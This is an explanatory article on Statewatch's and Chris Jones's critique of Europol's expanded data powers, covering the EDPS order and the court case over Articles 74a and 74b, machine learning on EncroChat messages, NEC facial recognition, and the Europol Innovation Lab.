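# Statewatch and Chris Jones on Europol's data powers and machine learning

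## Statewatch, Chris Jones and how Europol works

Europol, the European Union's police agency, is based in The Hague. It collects, analyses and shares police data for the member states, but its staff cannot arrest anyone. Statewatch is a London-based charity that researches policing, migration control and state secrecy in Europe. It has written about Europol since the 1990s, when the agency was a small drugs unit. Chris Jones, a researcher at Statewatch and its former director, and several colleagues have argued that EU lawmakers gave Europol the power to process huge datasets and build artificial intelligence (AI) tools while weakening the independent checks on that work.

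A small group founded Statewatch in 1991, a year after meeting in Strasbourg to discuss where Europe was going. European governments were about to bring policing and immigration policy into the EU's structures through the Maastricht Treaty, and outsiders could see little of what ministers were agreeing. Tony Bunyan, the first director, went to every meeting of the EU's justice and interior ministers as a journalist, questioned officials there, and passed on documents that governments had meant to keep secret. Statewatch gives this account of its history in *Member in the Spotlight* (2020), part of a series of member profiles by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. It adds that its complaints to the European Ombudsman led to more openness in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. Statewatch came to specialise in formal requests for official documents, and its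 *Research services* offers that experience to journalists, lawyers and activist groups. Grant-making trusts and individual donors fund the organisation. It campaigns as well as researches, so its reports take a side, but it publishes many of the papers behind them, which lets readers check the claims.

Jones joined Statewatch in 2010. According to his Statewatch staff profile, *Chris Jones*, he took over from Bunyan as Executive Director in September 2020, held the post until January 2026, and has worked only on research since February 2026. His successor is Alamara Khwaja Bettum.

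Most of the argument comes from two reports, which rely on different kinds of evidence. Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) based *Empowering the police, removing protections* on the text of the Europol Regulation, other EU laws and public documents, so anyone can check most of its claims by reading the law. It examines the 2022 amendments, Regulation (EU) 2022/991, which widened Europol's tasks and data powers from 28 June of that year. The report came out on 10 November 2022, according to *Statewatch Report on New Europol Mandate*, Riehle's (2022) summary for the legal journal *eucrim*.

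In *Automating Authority* (2025), Jones and Romain Lanneau, another Statewatch researcher, studied what they call "security AI", meaning AI for policing, border control, immigration, asylum and criminal justice. They drew on hundreds of pages of documents from EU institutions, agencies and working groups, according to Statewatch's press release, *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*. Many of these documents are plans, roadmaps and minutes, which are good evidence of what officials intended but weaker evidence of what police now use. Jones and Lanneau write that they found "no smoking guns". Lanneau alone wrote a later Statewatch article, *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026).

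### From a national police force to The Hague and back

Europol began as the Europol Drugs Unit in the early 1990s. Governments signed a convention to create a full agency in 1995, and its current legal basis is a 2016 Regulation. The Regulation lists the crimes Europol may deal with, including terrorism, drug trafficking, fraud and motor vehicle crime. With one exception, a crime must concern at least two member states before Europol can join an investigation.

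Suppose a gang robs jewellers in Belgium and then in the Netherlands. Belgian detectives have a phone number and a number plate. Belgium's Europol national unit, which links the country's police to the agency, sends both to The Hague over SIENA, Europol's secure messaging network. The details can then go into the Europol Information System (EIS), a database that police across the EU can search. When a Dutch officer searches for the same number plate and gets a hit, the two forces learn that they are chasing the same people.

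Europol's own analysts handle harder questions, using a separate data store called the Europol Analysis System. They work in Analysis Projects, most of which cover a type of crime or a theme. For example, AP Cola deals with cocaine and AP Dolphin with terrorist and violent extremist groups. AP Copper, however, is organised by ethnicity and concerns "ethnic Albanian criminal groups". The analysts look for links between cases and send their findings back to the national forces, which decide whether to search a house or arrest someone.

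The country or body that supplies the information can limit who sees it and for what purpose. It should also grade the information, or let Europol do so, with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the accuracy of the content. The lowest grade, X4, means that nobody can assess the source or corroborate what it said. Europol's files can therefore hold both rumour and court convictions, which the grades help to distinguish.

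Kilpatrick and Jones collected figures on how much these systems hold and how often police use them:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the EIS | 395,357 | 1,453,186 | 1,502,499 |
| Objects that are persons | 103,796 | 241,795 | not available |
| Searches of the EIS | 1,436,838 | 5,356,135 | 12,256,546 |
| SIENA messages | 869,858 | 1,242,403 | 1,542,606 |

An object is a single entry, and in 2019 about one in six was a person. The number of objects in the EIS nearly quadrupled over the five years, but between 2019 and 2021 it grew by only about 3 per cent, while searches more than doubled. Kilpatrick and Jones put much of the rise in searches down to easier access. One interface, QUEST, lets officers query Europol's data directly instead of going through their national unit. The object counts cover only searchable entries, not the bulk files that national forces had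 begun to send to The Hague for analysis.

Much of the material in the EIS comes from outside the EU. As of March 2020, member states had supplied 782,918 objects and third parties 731,885. Germany supplied the most of any member state. It is not known which third parties supplied the most, though a Europol presentation from February 2021 mentioned "daily feeds by the FBI".

### Whose data Europol may hold

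The Regulation allows Europol to hold data only on certain kinds of people, called data subject categories, which depend on the purpose. For cross-checking, which means searching for connections between records, Europol may hold data only on people suspected or convicted of a relevant crime and people whom police have reasonable grounds to think will commit one. For operational analysis, which supports particular criminal investigations, it may also hold data on victims, witnesses, informants, and the contacts and associates of suspects.

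In the jewellery case, the police might ask a phone company for every phone that connected to the mast beside one of the shops that afternoon. The robbers on that list are suspects, the jeweller is a victim, and a passer-by who saw the getaway car is a witness. The other few thousand phones belonged to people in nearby offices or on a passing tram, who fit no category. The 2016 Regulation, as first written, gave Europol no right to process their data. Data subject categorisation means going through such a list to establish who belongs in which category. This is slow for a list this long, and until someone has done it, nobody can say which entries Europol may lawfully keep.

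The limit exists because a police record does more harm the more widely it is shared. A mistaken entry in one town's files affects a person's dealings with that town's police, but if the same entry is held at Europol, forces across the EU and some outside it may find it and act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that checks how EU bodies handle personal data, has said that sharing at European level "significantly magnifies the potential impact and risks" for the person concerned.

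Statewatch's *Submission to the European Commission’s consultation on revising Europol’s mandate* (2020) overstated how strict the rule was by saying that Europol had no mandate to process data on non-suspects at all. The clause it quoted covers only cross-checking. For analysis, the 2016 Regulation already allowed Europol to process data on witnesses and victims, and excluded only people with no recognised connection to a crime. The 2022 amendments allow Europol to process data on these people too, if it is "investigative data" for a specific criminal investigation. That change followed a long dispute with the EDPS over datasets that Europol already held.

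National police forces supply most of the data and decide whom to call a suspect or an associate, so the categories also depend on their judgement. Kilpatrick and Jones give the example of Frank van der Linde, a peaceful Dutch activist. Dutch police put him under surveillance, labelled him a terrorist and passed his data to Europol, which deleted it only after he tried to use his legal right to see it. Kilpatrick and Jones think his case is "likely only the tip of the iceberg", given how often European police forces have kept files on protesters. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a single case cannot show how common the problem is at Europol. It does show that someone can be wrongly placed in even a tightly worded category.

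The EDPS is the main outside check on Europol's data processing. It can investigate Europol, admonish it and order it to delete data. Since 2022 it can also order Europol to bring its processing into line with the Regulation, suspend data flows to a particular recipient and, in some circumstances, impose a fine. These powers are remedies for things that have already gone wrong. Europol must also ask the EDPS for an opinion before starting certain risky kinds of data processing, a duty known as prior consultation. Statewatch's complaint about oversight is largely about this duty, which the 2022 amendments narrowed.

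### The argument over more police power

The European Commission announced in its work programme for 2020 that it would strengthen Europol's mandate "in order to reinforce operational police cooperation". It argued that serious crime crosses borders while police forces mostly work within their own countries, and that increasingly complex threats created "pressing operational needs". Companies that found evidence involving several countries often did not know which authority to tell. Investigators were also seizing more digital material, and a force that holds only its own country's records cannot see that a number on a seized phone matters to a case in another country. Europol can make that connection if the law allows it to examine the data.

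The Commission also had a legal reason. It acknowledged that the Regulation did not clearly reflect some of what Europol was already doing. In its 2020 submission, Statewatch agreed that the law and the agency's practice had to match, but disagreed that legalising the practice was the right way to do this. It wanted Europol to stop handling the data of people who were not suspects.

Jones objects to the approach to policing behind the new rules, not only to particular clauses. In the press release for Statewatch's 2022 report, *New Europol rules massively expand police powers and reduce rights protections*, he pointed out that the Commission published its proposals six months after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 had spread around the world. He said the protesters wanted ways of keeping the public safe that went beyond the "failed, traditional model of policing", but the EU chose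 to reinforce that model by encouraging Europol and the member states to gather vast quantities of data and to develop AI to examine it.

Street protests are relevant to Europol because its analyses depend on data that national police collect. If officers stop and record some groups more than others, that imbalance enters Europol's data and then the threat assessments it sends back to national forces. Kilpatrick and Jones cite Europol's own 2011 assessment of organised crime, which named Bulgarian and Romanian groups, "mostly of Roma ethnicity", among those probably most threatening to society. The researcher Eric Töpfer found that references to Roma disappeared from these assessments after Europol invited academics to review them in 2013. Kilpatrick and Jones suspect that the newer label, "mobile organised crime groups", partly carries on the old idea. Their evidence, the wording of published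 reports, shows that ethnic generalisation reached Europol's official output, but not how far the underlying records are skewed.

Jones has also questioned whether expanding police powers is the way to make people safer. In CIVICUS's *Interconnected police records facilitate cross-border access to information on protesters and activists*, an interview about a separate EU law on police data exchange, he rejected the idea that people must give up rights to be secure. He said safety comes from dealing with inequality, lack of opportunity and social exclusion, through measures such as schooling, jobs and healthcare that "do not require expanded police powers". This is a persuasive account of where crime comes from, but it doesn't address how police should handle the data they seize, which was the main subject of the Commission's case.

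Statewatch responded to the Commission more directly in its 2020 submission. The Commission had cited good recent experience of Europol's support for investigations as a reason to give it a stronger role in starting them. Statewatch replied that good results under the existing mandate suggested the mandate was sufficient. This answers the Commission's argument from success, but it would not answer a list of serious cases that failed because Europol lacked a power. Statewatch asked for something close to such a list when it called for a public assessment of every occasion on which a member state had refused Europol's request to open an investigation.

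It also wanted an independent evaluation of the agency before any reform, and a public debate that included people wrongly harmed by policing. The 2016 Regulation already required the Commission to evaluate Europol's effectiveness and working practices by 1 May 2022. According to Kilpatrick and Jones, no such evaluation appeared, and the amended law moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. Parliament and the Council therefore agreed the 2022 amendments without an evaluation that might have shown whether the new powers were necessary.

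Jones and his co-authors object that Europol is now allowed to process information about people with no known link to crime and to use police data to develop AI tools, while the EDPS has fewer chances to examine risky processing before it begins. In *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (2026), Wannes Bellaert of Ghent University makes a similar complaint about accountability in the Commission's June 2026 proposal for an entirely new Regulation.

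## Large datasets about people with no known link to crime

For several years before 2019, many national police forces sent Europol vast datasets and left the agency to work out whether it could lawfully process them. The Regulation made the sending force responsible for the legality of each transfer, but Kilpatrick and Jones recount that many forces ignored this safeguard. Riehle (2022), in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*, explains that the size of these datasets was the main reason they had not gone through data subject categorisation.

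An invented case shows why the sorting is difficult. Suppose French police, investigating drug traffickers, seize a server that ran an encrypted messaging app. It holds messages from 10,000 people, of whom 200 will turn out to be suspects. The police can name 40 of these when they send a copy of the server to Europol. They hope the agency's analysts will find the other 160 by comparing nicknames and phone numbers with files from other countries. The remaining 9,800 people used the app for ordinary purposes and fit no data subject category. (In a real case some of them would probably fit one, as victims, witnesses or associates.)

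The 2016 Regulation let Europol hold data on the 200 but not on the 9,800. But analysts had to go through everyone's messages to tell the two groups apart, and the Regulation had no explicit rule on how long they could take. Europol set no maximum period of its own, so it could have kept the messages of the 9,800 for years.

### The EDPS orders Europol to sort the data or delete it

Catherine De Bolle, then Europol's executive director, reported what the agency called its "big data challenge" to the EDPS after the practice had gone on for years. PogoWasRight's *A data black hole* reproduces a statement in which Europol dated the report to 1 April 2019 and said it had wanted guidance. The EDPS opened an inquiry the same month, according to its later questions and answers (EDPS, 2022).

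On 17 September 2020 the EDPS admonished Europol, a formal finding that it had broken the law. EDRi's *The EU’s own ‘Snowden Scandal’* (2022) quotes the EDPS's finding that the datasets posed "high risks for data subjects". The EDPS set no deadline for deleting data, but asked Europol to propose an action plan with its own measures for reducing the risks.

Europol delivered the plan two months later, but when the EDPS pressed for a maximum retention period, the agency refused to set one. It asked the EDPS to accept the limits in the amendments the Commission had proposed in December 2020, which Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. Those limits would have applied only to data that arrived after the new law took effect, not to the datasets that had led to the inquiry.

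The EDPS eventually issued an order on 3 January 2022 and announced it in a press release a week later (EDPS, 2022). Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2025), who as advocate general was advising the EU's Court of Justice on the lawsuit that followed, gives the order's terms in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025*. Europol had six months from receipt to finish categorising each dataset that arrived from 4 January 2022 onwards, and twelve months for everything it already held. It had to erase whatever it had not categorised by the deadline.

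The EDPS took the six-month limit by analogy from Article 18(6) of the 2016 Regulation, which gave Europol up to six months to decide whether incoming data was relevant to its tasks. Its finding of a breach was well founded, because the Regulation listed the permitted categories, but its choice of six months was easier to dispute, since lawmakers had never set a period for this kind of sorting.

If the invented server had reached The Hague on 1 February 2022, Europol would have had until 1 August to find the 200 suspects. If it had arrived in 2021, the deadline would have been 3 January 2023. At either deadline, Europol would have had to delete the messages of the other 9,800 people, along with those of any suspects its analysts had not yet found. The order bound only Europol, so the French police could have kept their own copy.

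The amount of data at stake is less certain. TechCentral.ie's *Europol ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data* (2022) attributes figures of four petabytes (four million gigabytes) and 250,000 individuals to the *Guardian* newspaper. Kilpatrick and Jones also give four petabytes as a reported figure. A full copy of a single computer can include films and system files, so the amount of storage is a poor guide to how many people were in the data and does not indicate how many of them had no link to crime.

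### Europol and the Commission object

Europol replied that the datasets came from "lawful, judicial investigations". The agency had not gathered the material in secret or on its own initiative, but the data's origin does not settle whether Europol could keep it. In the invented case, a French judge's warrant would entitle French police to seize the server, but Europol would still need a basis in its own Regulation to hold the copy.

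Europol's better argument was that six months was often too short. Investigators often cannot know which records matter until they have analysed them, and sometimes not until another force finds something. One of the 160 unidentified traffickers might appear on the server only under a nickname, which is no help until Spanish police find the same nickname on a phone two years later. If Europol has deleted the messages by then, it cannot connect the two. Europol said that its support "frequently entails a period longer than six months", according to Arab News' *Europol told to erase data on individuals not linked to crime*, and gave terrorism, cybercrime, drug trafficking and child abuse as examples of the work affected. A Commission spokeswoman told the news agency AFP that datasets had grown and often took time to sift.

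IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) reports that Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk of the order "huge". Europol said the order affected its ability to analyse large and complex datasets at the request of national police.

These are good reasons for allowing more than six months, but weaker reasons for having no limit, which Europol had defended until then. Almost any record might become useful one day, so possible future relevance could justify keeping almost any record indefinitely. The EDPS had also accepted that sorting takes time, since it did not order immediate deletion. The remaining dispute was over how long Europol could keep people's data while it looked for suspects, and whether it could ever keep the data of people who turned out not to be suspects.

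### How the 2022 amendments answered the order

Parliament and the Council settled both points in Europol's favour. Under the amended Article 18, Europol may process a new dataset for up to 18 months to categorise it, or longer in justified cases, up to a maximum of three years. That is three to six times what the EDPS had allowed. During this time Europol must keep the data functionally separate from its other data, and it must delete any that falls outside the permitted categories. Europol's Management Board then adopted the detailed rules for this sorting without first consulting the EDPS. According to Kilpatrick and Jones, this breached the new Regulation.

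Article 18a lets Europol keep data on people even after it knows they fit no category. The data must relate to a specific criminal investigation and come from a member state, a non-EU country, the European Public Prosecutor's Office or Eurojust (the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors). Europol must also conclude that it cannot support the investigation without processing the data. It may then use the data for operational analysis and, in "exceptional and duly justified cases", for cross-checking.

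Europol may keep investigative data until the court proceedings end, or longer if a related investigation is still going on in the EU, with no fixed limit in months. If Europol uses the data for cross-checking, it must send the EDPS its reasons, but only after the investigation is over. When the data comes from a non-EU country, Europol must delete it if the amount is "manifestly disproportionate" or if collecting it obviously violated fundamental rights. Kilpatrick and Jones doubt that anyone can enforce this safeguard. A Europol analyst will often be unable to find out how a foreign police force obtained a file.

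If Europol received the invented server today, it would have at least 18 months to look for the 200 suspects. If the French police needed only the suspects' messages, Europol would then delete those of the other 9,800 people. If they needed the whole set, perhaps to reconstruct how the traffickers recruited customers through the app, Europol could keep all 10,000 people's data under Article 18a. If the trial and appeals lasted six years, Europol could keep the messages of the 9,800 for that long, and a related case in Belgium could extend the period again. Under separate rules on research, Europol may also use data it receives from police forces to develop software.

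Neither article covered the datasets Europol already held, which the EDPS had told it to categorise within twelve months, so lawmakers added Articles 74a and 74b. Article 74a lets Europol treat the older data as investigative data if it supports an ongoing investigation. Article 74b gives Europol 18 months, again with a possible extension, to categorise the data it held when the new law took effect.

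Council papers leave little doubt that these two articles were a response to the EDPS's order. France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, proposed a new Article 74a, and national delegations discussed it on 19 January, sixteen days after the order. In a document of 24 January, which Campos Sánchez-Bordona quotes, the Presidency wrote that the EDPS decision "could have operational consequences for Europol's action" and confirmed the need to adopt the regulation quickly. The new article would clarify the position of data that Europol already had, "in particular in the context of" the order. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council had included both articles in the text by 1 February. The amended Regulation took effect on 28 June, about six months before the EDPS's deadline for the older data.

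### The EDPS goes to court

In July 2022 the EDPS asked Europol whether it was still carrying out the order. Europol answered on 22 August that it was implementing certain points, but could not yet comment on the position as of 3 January 2023, when the deadline would expire. It added that it had already deleted some datasets without applying the new articles to them.

The EDPS sued Parliament and the Council on 16 September 2022, asking the EU's General Court to annul Articles 74a and 74b. Eucrim's *EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation* explains that these provisions let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process datasets they had already shared. The EDPS objected to lawmakers undoing a decision it had already taken under the old rules, not to their changing the rules for future data. A supervisor that expects lawmakers to overturn its decisions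 may start to make milder ones, a danger the EDPS called "anticipatory obedience".

The judges in the case, T-578/22, never considered that argument, because they first had to decide whether the EDPS was entitled to sue. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law. The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions may sue to protect their own prerogatives. Anyone else challenging a law like this one must show that it concerns them directly and individually.

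The EDPS argued that it should not have to pass this test. In 1990 the Court of Justice had allowed the European Parliament to sue to defend its prerogatives, although the treaty did not then give Parliament that right, and the EDPS wanted the same treatment. If that argument failed, the EDPS said, Articles 74a and 74b concerned it directly because they neutralised its order. The Council answered that the EDPS could then challenge every new law on data protection, and the Commission warned that all the other EU agencies could claim the same right.

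On 6 September 2023 the General Court declared the action inadmissible. It held that the Parliament had no other remedy in 1990, whereas the EDPS could sue on the same terms as any other legal person. The court found that the EDPS did not meet those terms, because Articles 74a and 74b changed the rules it supervises without changing its own powers. The articles also left Europol some discretion over whether to keep processing the data, so they did not take effect automatically.

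The EDPS appealed, and Campos Sánchez-Bordona sided with it on the second point. He agreed that the EDPS had no special right to sue, but he found it hard to dispute that the two articles were a "tailored" response to the order, which had become final because Europol had not challenged it. He reasoned that a provision written to counteract one decision by one authority concerns that authority directly and individually. He proposed sending the case back to the General Court for a ruling on the substance. He did not say that the EDPS should win there, and he thought that lawmakers may generally change the rules an authority applies without infringing its independence.

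The Court of Justice did not follow his advice and dismissed the appeal on 17 November 2026, in case C-698/23 P. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, reported that the judges did not regard the EDPS as a constitutional body. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a critical commentary on a Swedish campaign site, explains that the Court saw no loss of formal powers and so no direct effect on the EDPS's legal position. He objects that the EDPS had instead complained that its order had lost its practical effect.

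Alexandersson points out that the judgment does not mean Articles 74a and 74b are lawful. No court has decided whether they respect fundamental rights or the independence of the EDPS. The governments and institutions that could have brought the case without showing direct concern were mostly the ones that had just negotiated the law. A person whose data Europol kept under these articles could still challenge their validity in a case about that data, but people in an unsorted dataset rarely know they are in it.

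Alexandersson's headline goes too far in saying that the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless. The EDPS can still investigate Europol and order it to obey the current rules, and people still turn to it. In July 2026 the migration campaign group Front-Lex asked it to ban Europol's unlawful data processing, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). But the EDPS cannot defend one of its decisions in court, on the grounds it used here, after lawmakers have overridden that decision.

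### Did lawmakers legalise illegal conduct?

Kilpatrick and Jones write that the 2022 amendments legalise "an activity that was previously illegal". The evidence that it was illegal comes from the EDPS, which found a breach in 2020 and concluded in 2022 that Europol had still not corrected it. No court reviewed these findings, but Europol could have contested the order and chose not to. Europol's statement that it had followed the EDPS's guidance since 2019 is hard to reconcile with its refusal to set a retention period.

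"Legalise" is accurate for data that arrived after June 2022, but it is not a strong criticism. Legislatures often change a law when they think it forbids something useful. The Commission had proposed these amendments more than a year before the order, and the EDPS had welcomed the proposal, with some reservations.

The charge is much stronger for the data Europol already held. Lawmakers knew that the supervisor had set a deadline for sorting or deleting particular datasets, and within a month they had drafted provisions that let Europol keep those datasets for longer. Parliament denies that the provisions are retroactive, and in one sense it has a case, because they allowed Europol to go on holding the data from June 2022 but did not withdraw the finding that it had broken the law before then. They also kept a duty to delete data that met neither article's conditions. This distinction made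 little difference to the people in the datasets, since Europol could keep messages that it would otherwise have had to erase by January 2023. How much data it kept in this way is not publicly known.

All these time limits protect people whom the police have not labelled. They would not have helped Frank van der Linde, a peaceful Dutch activist whom Dutch police called a terrorist. That label fits a permitted category, so his data would have passed categorisation at once under either the old rules or the new ones. In the invented case, if the French police wrongly named one of the 9,800 as a trafficker, she would become the 201st suspect, and Europol's analysts would have little reason to question the label. Van der Linde was still in dispute with Europol when Kilpatrick and Jones published their report in November 2022.

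## Machine learning at Europol and the EU Innovation Hub

In 2020 European police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that criminals used, and obtained more than 60 million messages. Europol's main role was to pass them from the forces that collected them to those that needed them. According to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, an investigation based on internal documents, Europol also copied the messages into its own systems for its analysts to study. One analyst reading a message every five seconds, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need more than 28 years to read them all.

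Europol turned to machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. It planned to develop seven of these trained programs, called models, and run them once over all the EncroChat messages so that its analysts would have fewer to check.

### Training models on EncroChat messages

Europol intended to start with models already trained on more general data. It would use some unchanged, including one that compares faces, and train others, including the language model BERT, further on police data. For this kind of further training, analysts usually mark a sample of messages as relevant or irrelevant, and the model is adjusted until its results resemble theirs.

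In October 2020 Europol asked the EDPS informally whether the law allowed this and whether the project needed prior consultation. Europol argued that prior consultation was unnecessary because machine learning was not a new type of processing with specific risks. The EDPS disagreed and opened a formal consultation in February 2021, according to Jones and Lanneau.

The outcome was the EDPS's *Opinion on a Prior Consultation Requested by Europol* (2022), dated 5 March 2021 but published the following year with long passages removed. The EDPS accepted that Europol could use finished models to sort messages as part of operational analysis. It was less sure about training them, because the Regulation let Europol process this data to support criminal investigations, and the EDPS found it "not obvious" that developing software with the data counted as support.

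The EDPS also concluded that it had too little information to assess whether the project complied with the Regulation. Europol had set out some risks and safeguards, but its notification "completely lacks any description of the processing operations". Europol had not explained what would happen if a model learned from incorrect data. For the face comparison model, it cited an accuracy of 99.8 per cent on a standard set of photographs, without showing whether the figure held for different ethnicities and ages. The EDPS was more satisfied with Europol's plan to have staff check every result, and wrote that this human involvement "appears to be meaningful".

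Europol paused the work, and in September 2021 ten EDPS inspectors went to The Hague to see how it had developed the models. Computer Weekly reports that they found Europol had written almost nothing about monitoring the training while it was under way. The documents it had given the EDPS were written after development stopped and only partly reflected what its data team had done. The inspectors also found that risks from bias and statistical inaccuracy "were not considered". Seven months earlier, Europol had assured the EDPS that strict safeguards against bias applied to the training.

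These findings are good reason to distrust Europol's early assurances about its models. They do not show that the models harmed anyone, since Europol never used them in an investigation.

### The 2021 policy on machine learning

On 11 June 2021, between the opinion and the inspection, Europol adopted internal rules titled *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021). Statewatch obtained a copy through an access request in 2024, with the examples of actual models blacked out.

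Europol wrote that the policy "does not cover predictive policing or automated decision making". This limits the policy's scope but does not itself ban either practice. The policy's list of unacceptable uses does not include predictive policing, although Europol describes the list as incomplete. Europol does say that its models will not make automatic decisions, and it requires a member of staff to validate any output before it goes into an analysis or report.

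The rules on bias leave more room for judgement. If training data reflects discrimination, Europol must replace it "whenever possible". If Europol cannot measure the bias or reduce it to an acceptable level, it must decide whether the model is still fit for use with a warning. The policy also treats training as preparation for operational analysis, which settles the legal question in Europol's favour.

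Europol says it develops models because some member states lack the tools and expertise to examine large datasets, and because without European tools, police would depend on external companies, often based outside the EU. It also points out that a model can be useful without being very accurate. Images of torture may be so rare in a huge collection of pictures that software helps investigators even if it finds only some of them. This is a fair point about searching for evidence, where a person can check each image and discard the mistakes, but it would be a poor reason to tolerate errors in software that identifies suspects.

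Europol has kept adding to what it calls its Machine Learning Toolbox. In 2025 it consulted the EDPS about new models and using existing ones for data subject categorisation, according to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Software could greatly speed up this sorting, which was central to the dispute over large datasets, but its mistakes would affect whose data Europol keeps. Europol also paused a consultation on software that blurs children's faces because it was still unclear which rules governed training on data from open sources.

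### Facial recognition

Europol has had a facial recognition system called FACE since 2016. In October 2023 it consulted the EDPS about a newer one, NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. NEC advertises the software for scanning live video, but Europol uses it only on pictures and recordings it receives. Choosing NEC's software is in tension with the 2021 policy, in which Europol said that relying on outside vendors "clearly poses much higher risks" than developing tools within the EU.

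Europol wanted to use the software for operational analysis, cross-checking and deciding whether incoming data was relevant to its work. Jones and Lanneau found that Europol had submitted an impact assessment only for operational analysis. The EDPS therefore could not say whether the other uses were strictly necessary and proportionate, as the Regulation requires for biometric data. Europol had also failed to specify whose faces it would search for. Its files include victims and witnesses, who have more reason than suspects to object to a face search.

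The EDPS asked for a pilot project, a plan for moving images out of FACE, and more information on accuracy for children under 12. Europol decided not to process those children's faces, and signed a contract with NEC in October 2024. It told Computer Weekly that trained experts in a unit dealing with child sexual exploitation use the software. Excluding children under 12 protects them from false matches, but the software then cannot help to identify victims of that age.

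Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, has not opposed facial recognition in this field. In *Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG)*, a speech to the parliamentarians who monitor Europol, Wiewiórowski (2025) said that linking different sources of child abuse material could pass the necessity test. He refused to give biometrics general approval and wanted each use assessed separately.

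The evidence on the software's accuracy is mixed. Europol cited two studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but in one of them NIST stated that it had not used images from the internet or video surveillance, the kind Europol handles. In a related NIST report, NEC's algorithm had an identification error rate of up to 38 per cent on photographs taken in poor light. NEC replied that its software came first in NIST's most recent tests and that Britain's National Physical Laboratory had found no false identifications in typical live use. Europol does not use the software live, so the British result is weak evidence of its accuracy on dark frames from seized videos.

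The EDPS inspected the system in July 2025. The EDPS's published *Executive summary* (2026) blacks out the product names, but its description of an old system and its replacement fits FACE and NeoFace Watch. Europol was still running both, and the old one was producing leads from images below the current quality standard. The newer system returned 50 possible matches for every search, although the EDPS had recommended a minimum score or a shorter list.

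If the person in the picture is not in Europol's database, all those 50 matches are wrong, and the reviewers have to reject every one. The inspectors raised no specific issue with the reviewers' work. But the system's logs did not record the match scores or the order in which the faces appeared, so an auditor could not check whether reviewers tended to accept whichever face came first. By default, the system also kept only the latest 250,000 log entries instead of three years' worth.

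### Research on police data

The 2022 amendments gave Europol a separate power to use personal data for research and innovation, under conditions set out in Article 33a. The power mainly benefits the Europol Innovation Lab, the unit that finds, tests and develops technology for police forces.

Kilpatrick and Jones wrote in 2022 that Europol could reuse data for research without the provider's permission. This appears to be a mistake, since the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which evaluates the amendments, lists the provider's consent among the conditions in Article 33a. If French police send Europol a seized server, they can therefore refuse to let its data be used in a research project, although the people whose messages are on the server have no comparable veto.

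Europol's executive director must approve each project after an impact assessment and consultation with the agency's data protection and fundamental rights officers. Europol must also inform the EDPS and its own Management Board. It then copies the data into an isolated environment. Only specifically authorised staff from Europol, national authorities and other EU agencies may access it. They may not transfer the data or use the research to make decisions about the people whose data it uses. Europol must erase the copy when the project or the storage period ends.

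These protections are substantial, but they cover only the research, not how police later use the resulting tools. For example, Europol must delete the recordings it used to develop a voice recognition tool, but police can keep using the tool against other people. The EDPS also has a smaller role than in prior consultation, since Article 33a requires Europol to inform it of a project but not to wait for its opinion.

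### From an idea to a police tool

In *Building the infrastructure*, a chapter of Statewatch's 2025 report, Jones and Lanneau use internal papers to describe a planned "Research and Innovation Pipeline". It begins with scouting, in which Europol staff and their partners look for promising technology in EU-funded research, universities, companies and national police forces. They then select candidates for testing. According to an internal paper from February 2023, their interests included recognising faces, identifying people by their voices, guessing age and gender from speech, and detecting faked images.

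Europol tests tools in a sandbox called ODIN (Operational Data for Innovation). It planned two areas, both only for its own staff. The first would contain no personal data, which made it quicker and cheaper to build. Staff would then move tools that looked promising to the second area and test them on "a live, operational dataset containing personal data". If a tool passed the legal and security checks, Europol could put it into use or share it through the Europol Tool Repository, an online library for police forces. By September 2023 the repository had 24 tools and more than 1,500 users.

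The European Commission says Europol finished ODIN in 2023, but the first project to use personal data there was much more modest than the list of research interests. National police asked the Innovation Lab for software to make voices clearer in recordings where road noise drowned out the speech. The Lab compared existing algorithms on real police recordings, and a person judged the quality of the results. By December 2025 it had completed this tool and was planning three more projects: detecting faked faces, detecting artificially generated child abuse images, and translating a rare language.

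The EDPS struggled to get information about this work. At a meeting in January 2024, Europol officials promised to send it their research policies and details of planned projects. By 1 October they had sent neither, so the EDPS wrote to ask whether Europol had started any research and how it was complying with the rules. Statewatch could not find out how Europol replied. In 2025 the EDPS received its first notifications of projects, and it was still assessing them when it completed its annual report in February 2026. It was also trying to clarify what counts as a research project and as "operational personal data".

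ODIN was ready before the EDPS had seen the policies for using it, and the EDPS was still working out what basic terms meant after the first projects had begun. The delay does not prove that Europol ran projects in secret.

### The Innovation Hub and the police lobby

EU interior ministers approved plans for an innovation lab at Europol in December 2019. In early 2020 the Council's internal security committee agreed the mandate of a related body, the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security. The Lab works directly on technology, while the Hub, which the Lab hosts, is a forum where EU bodies coordinate their projects. The Hub's members include Europol, the border agency Frontex, the asylum agency, the European Commission and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The rights agency's membership means that the Hub is not made up only of police bodies, but it does not show how much influence the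 agency has.

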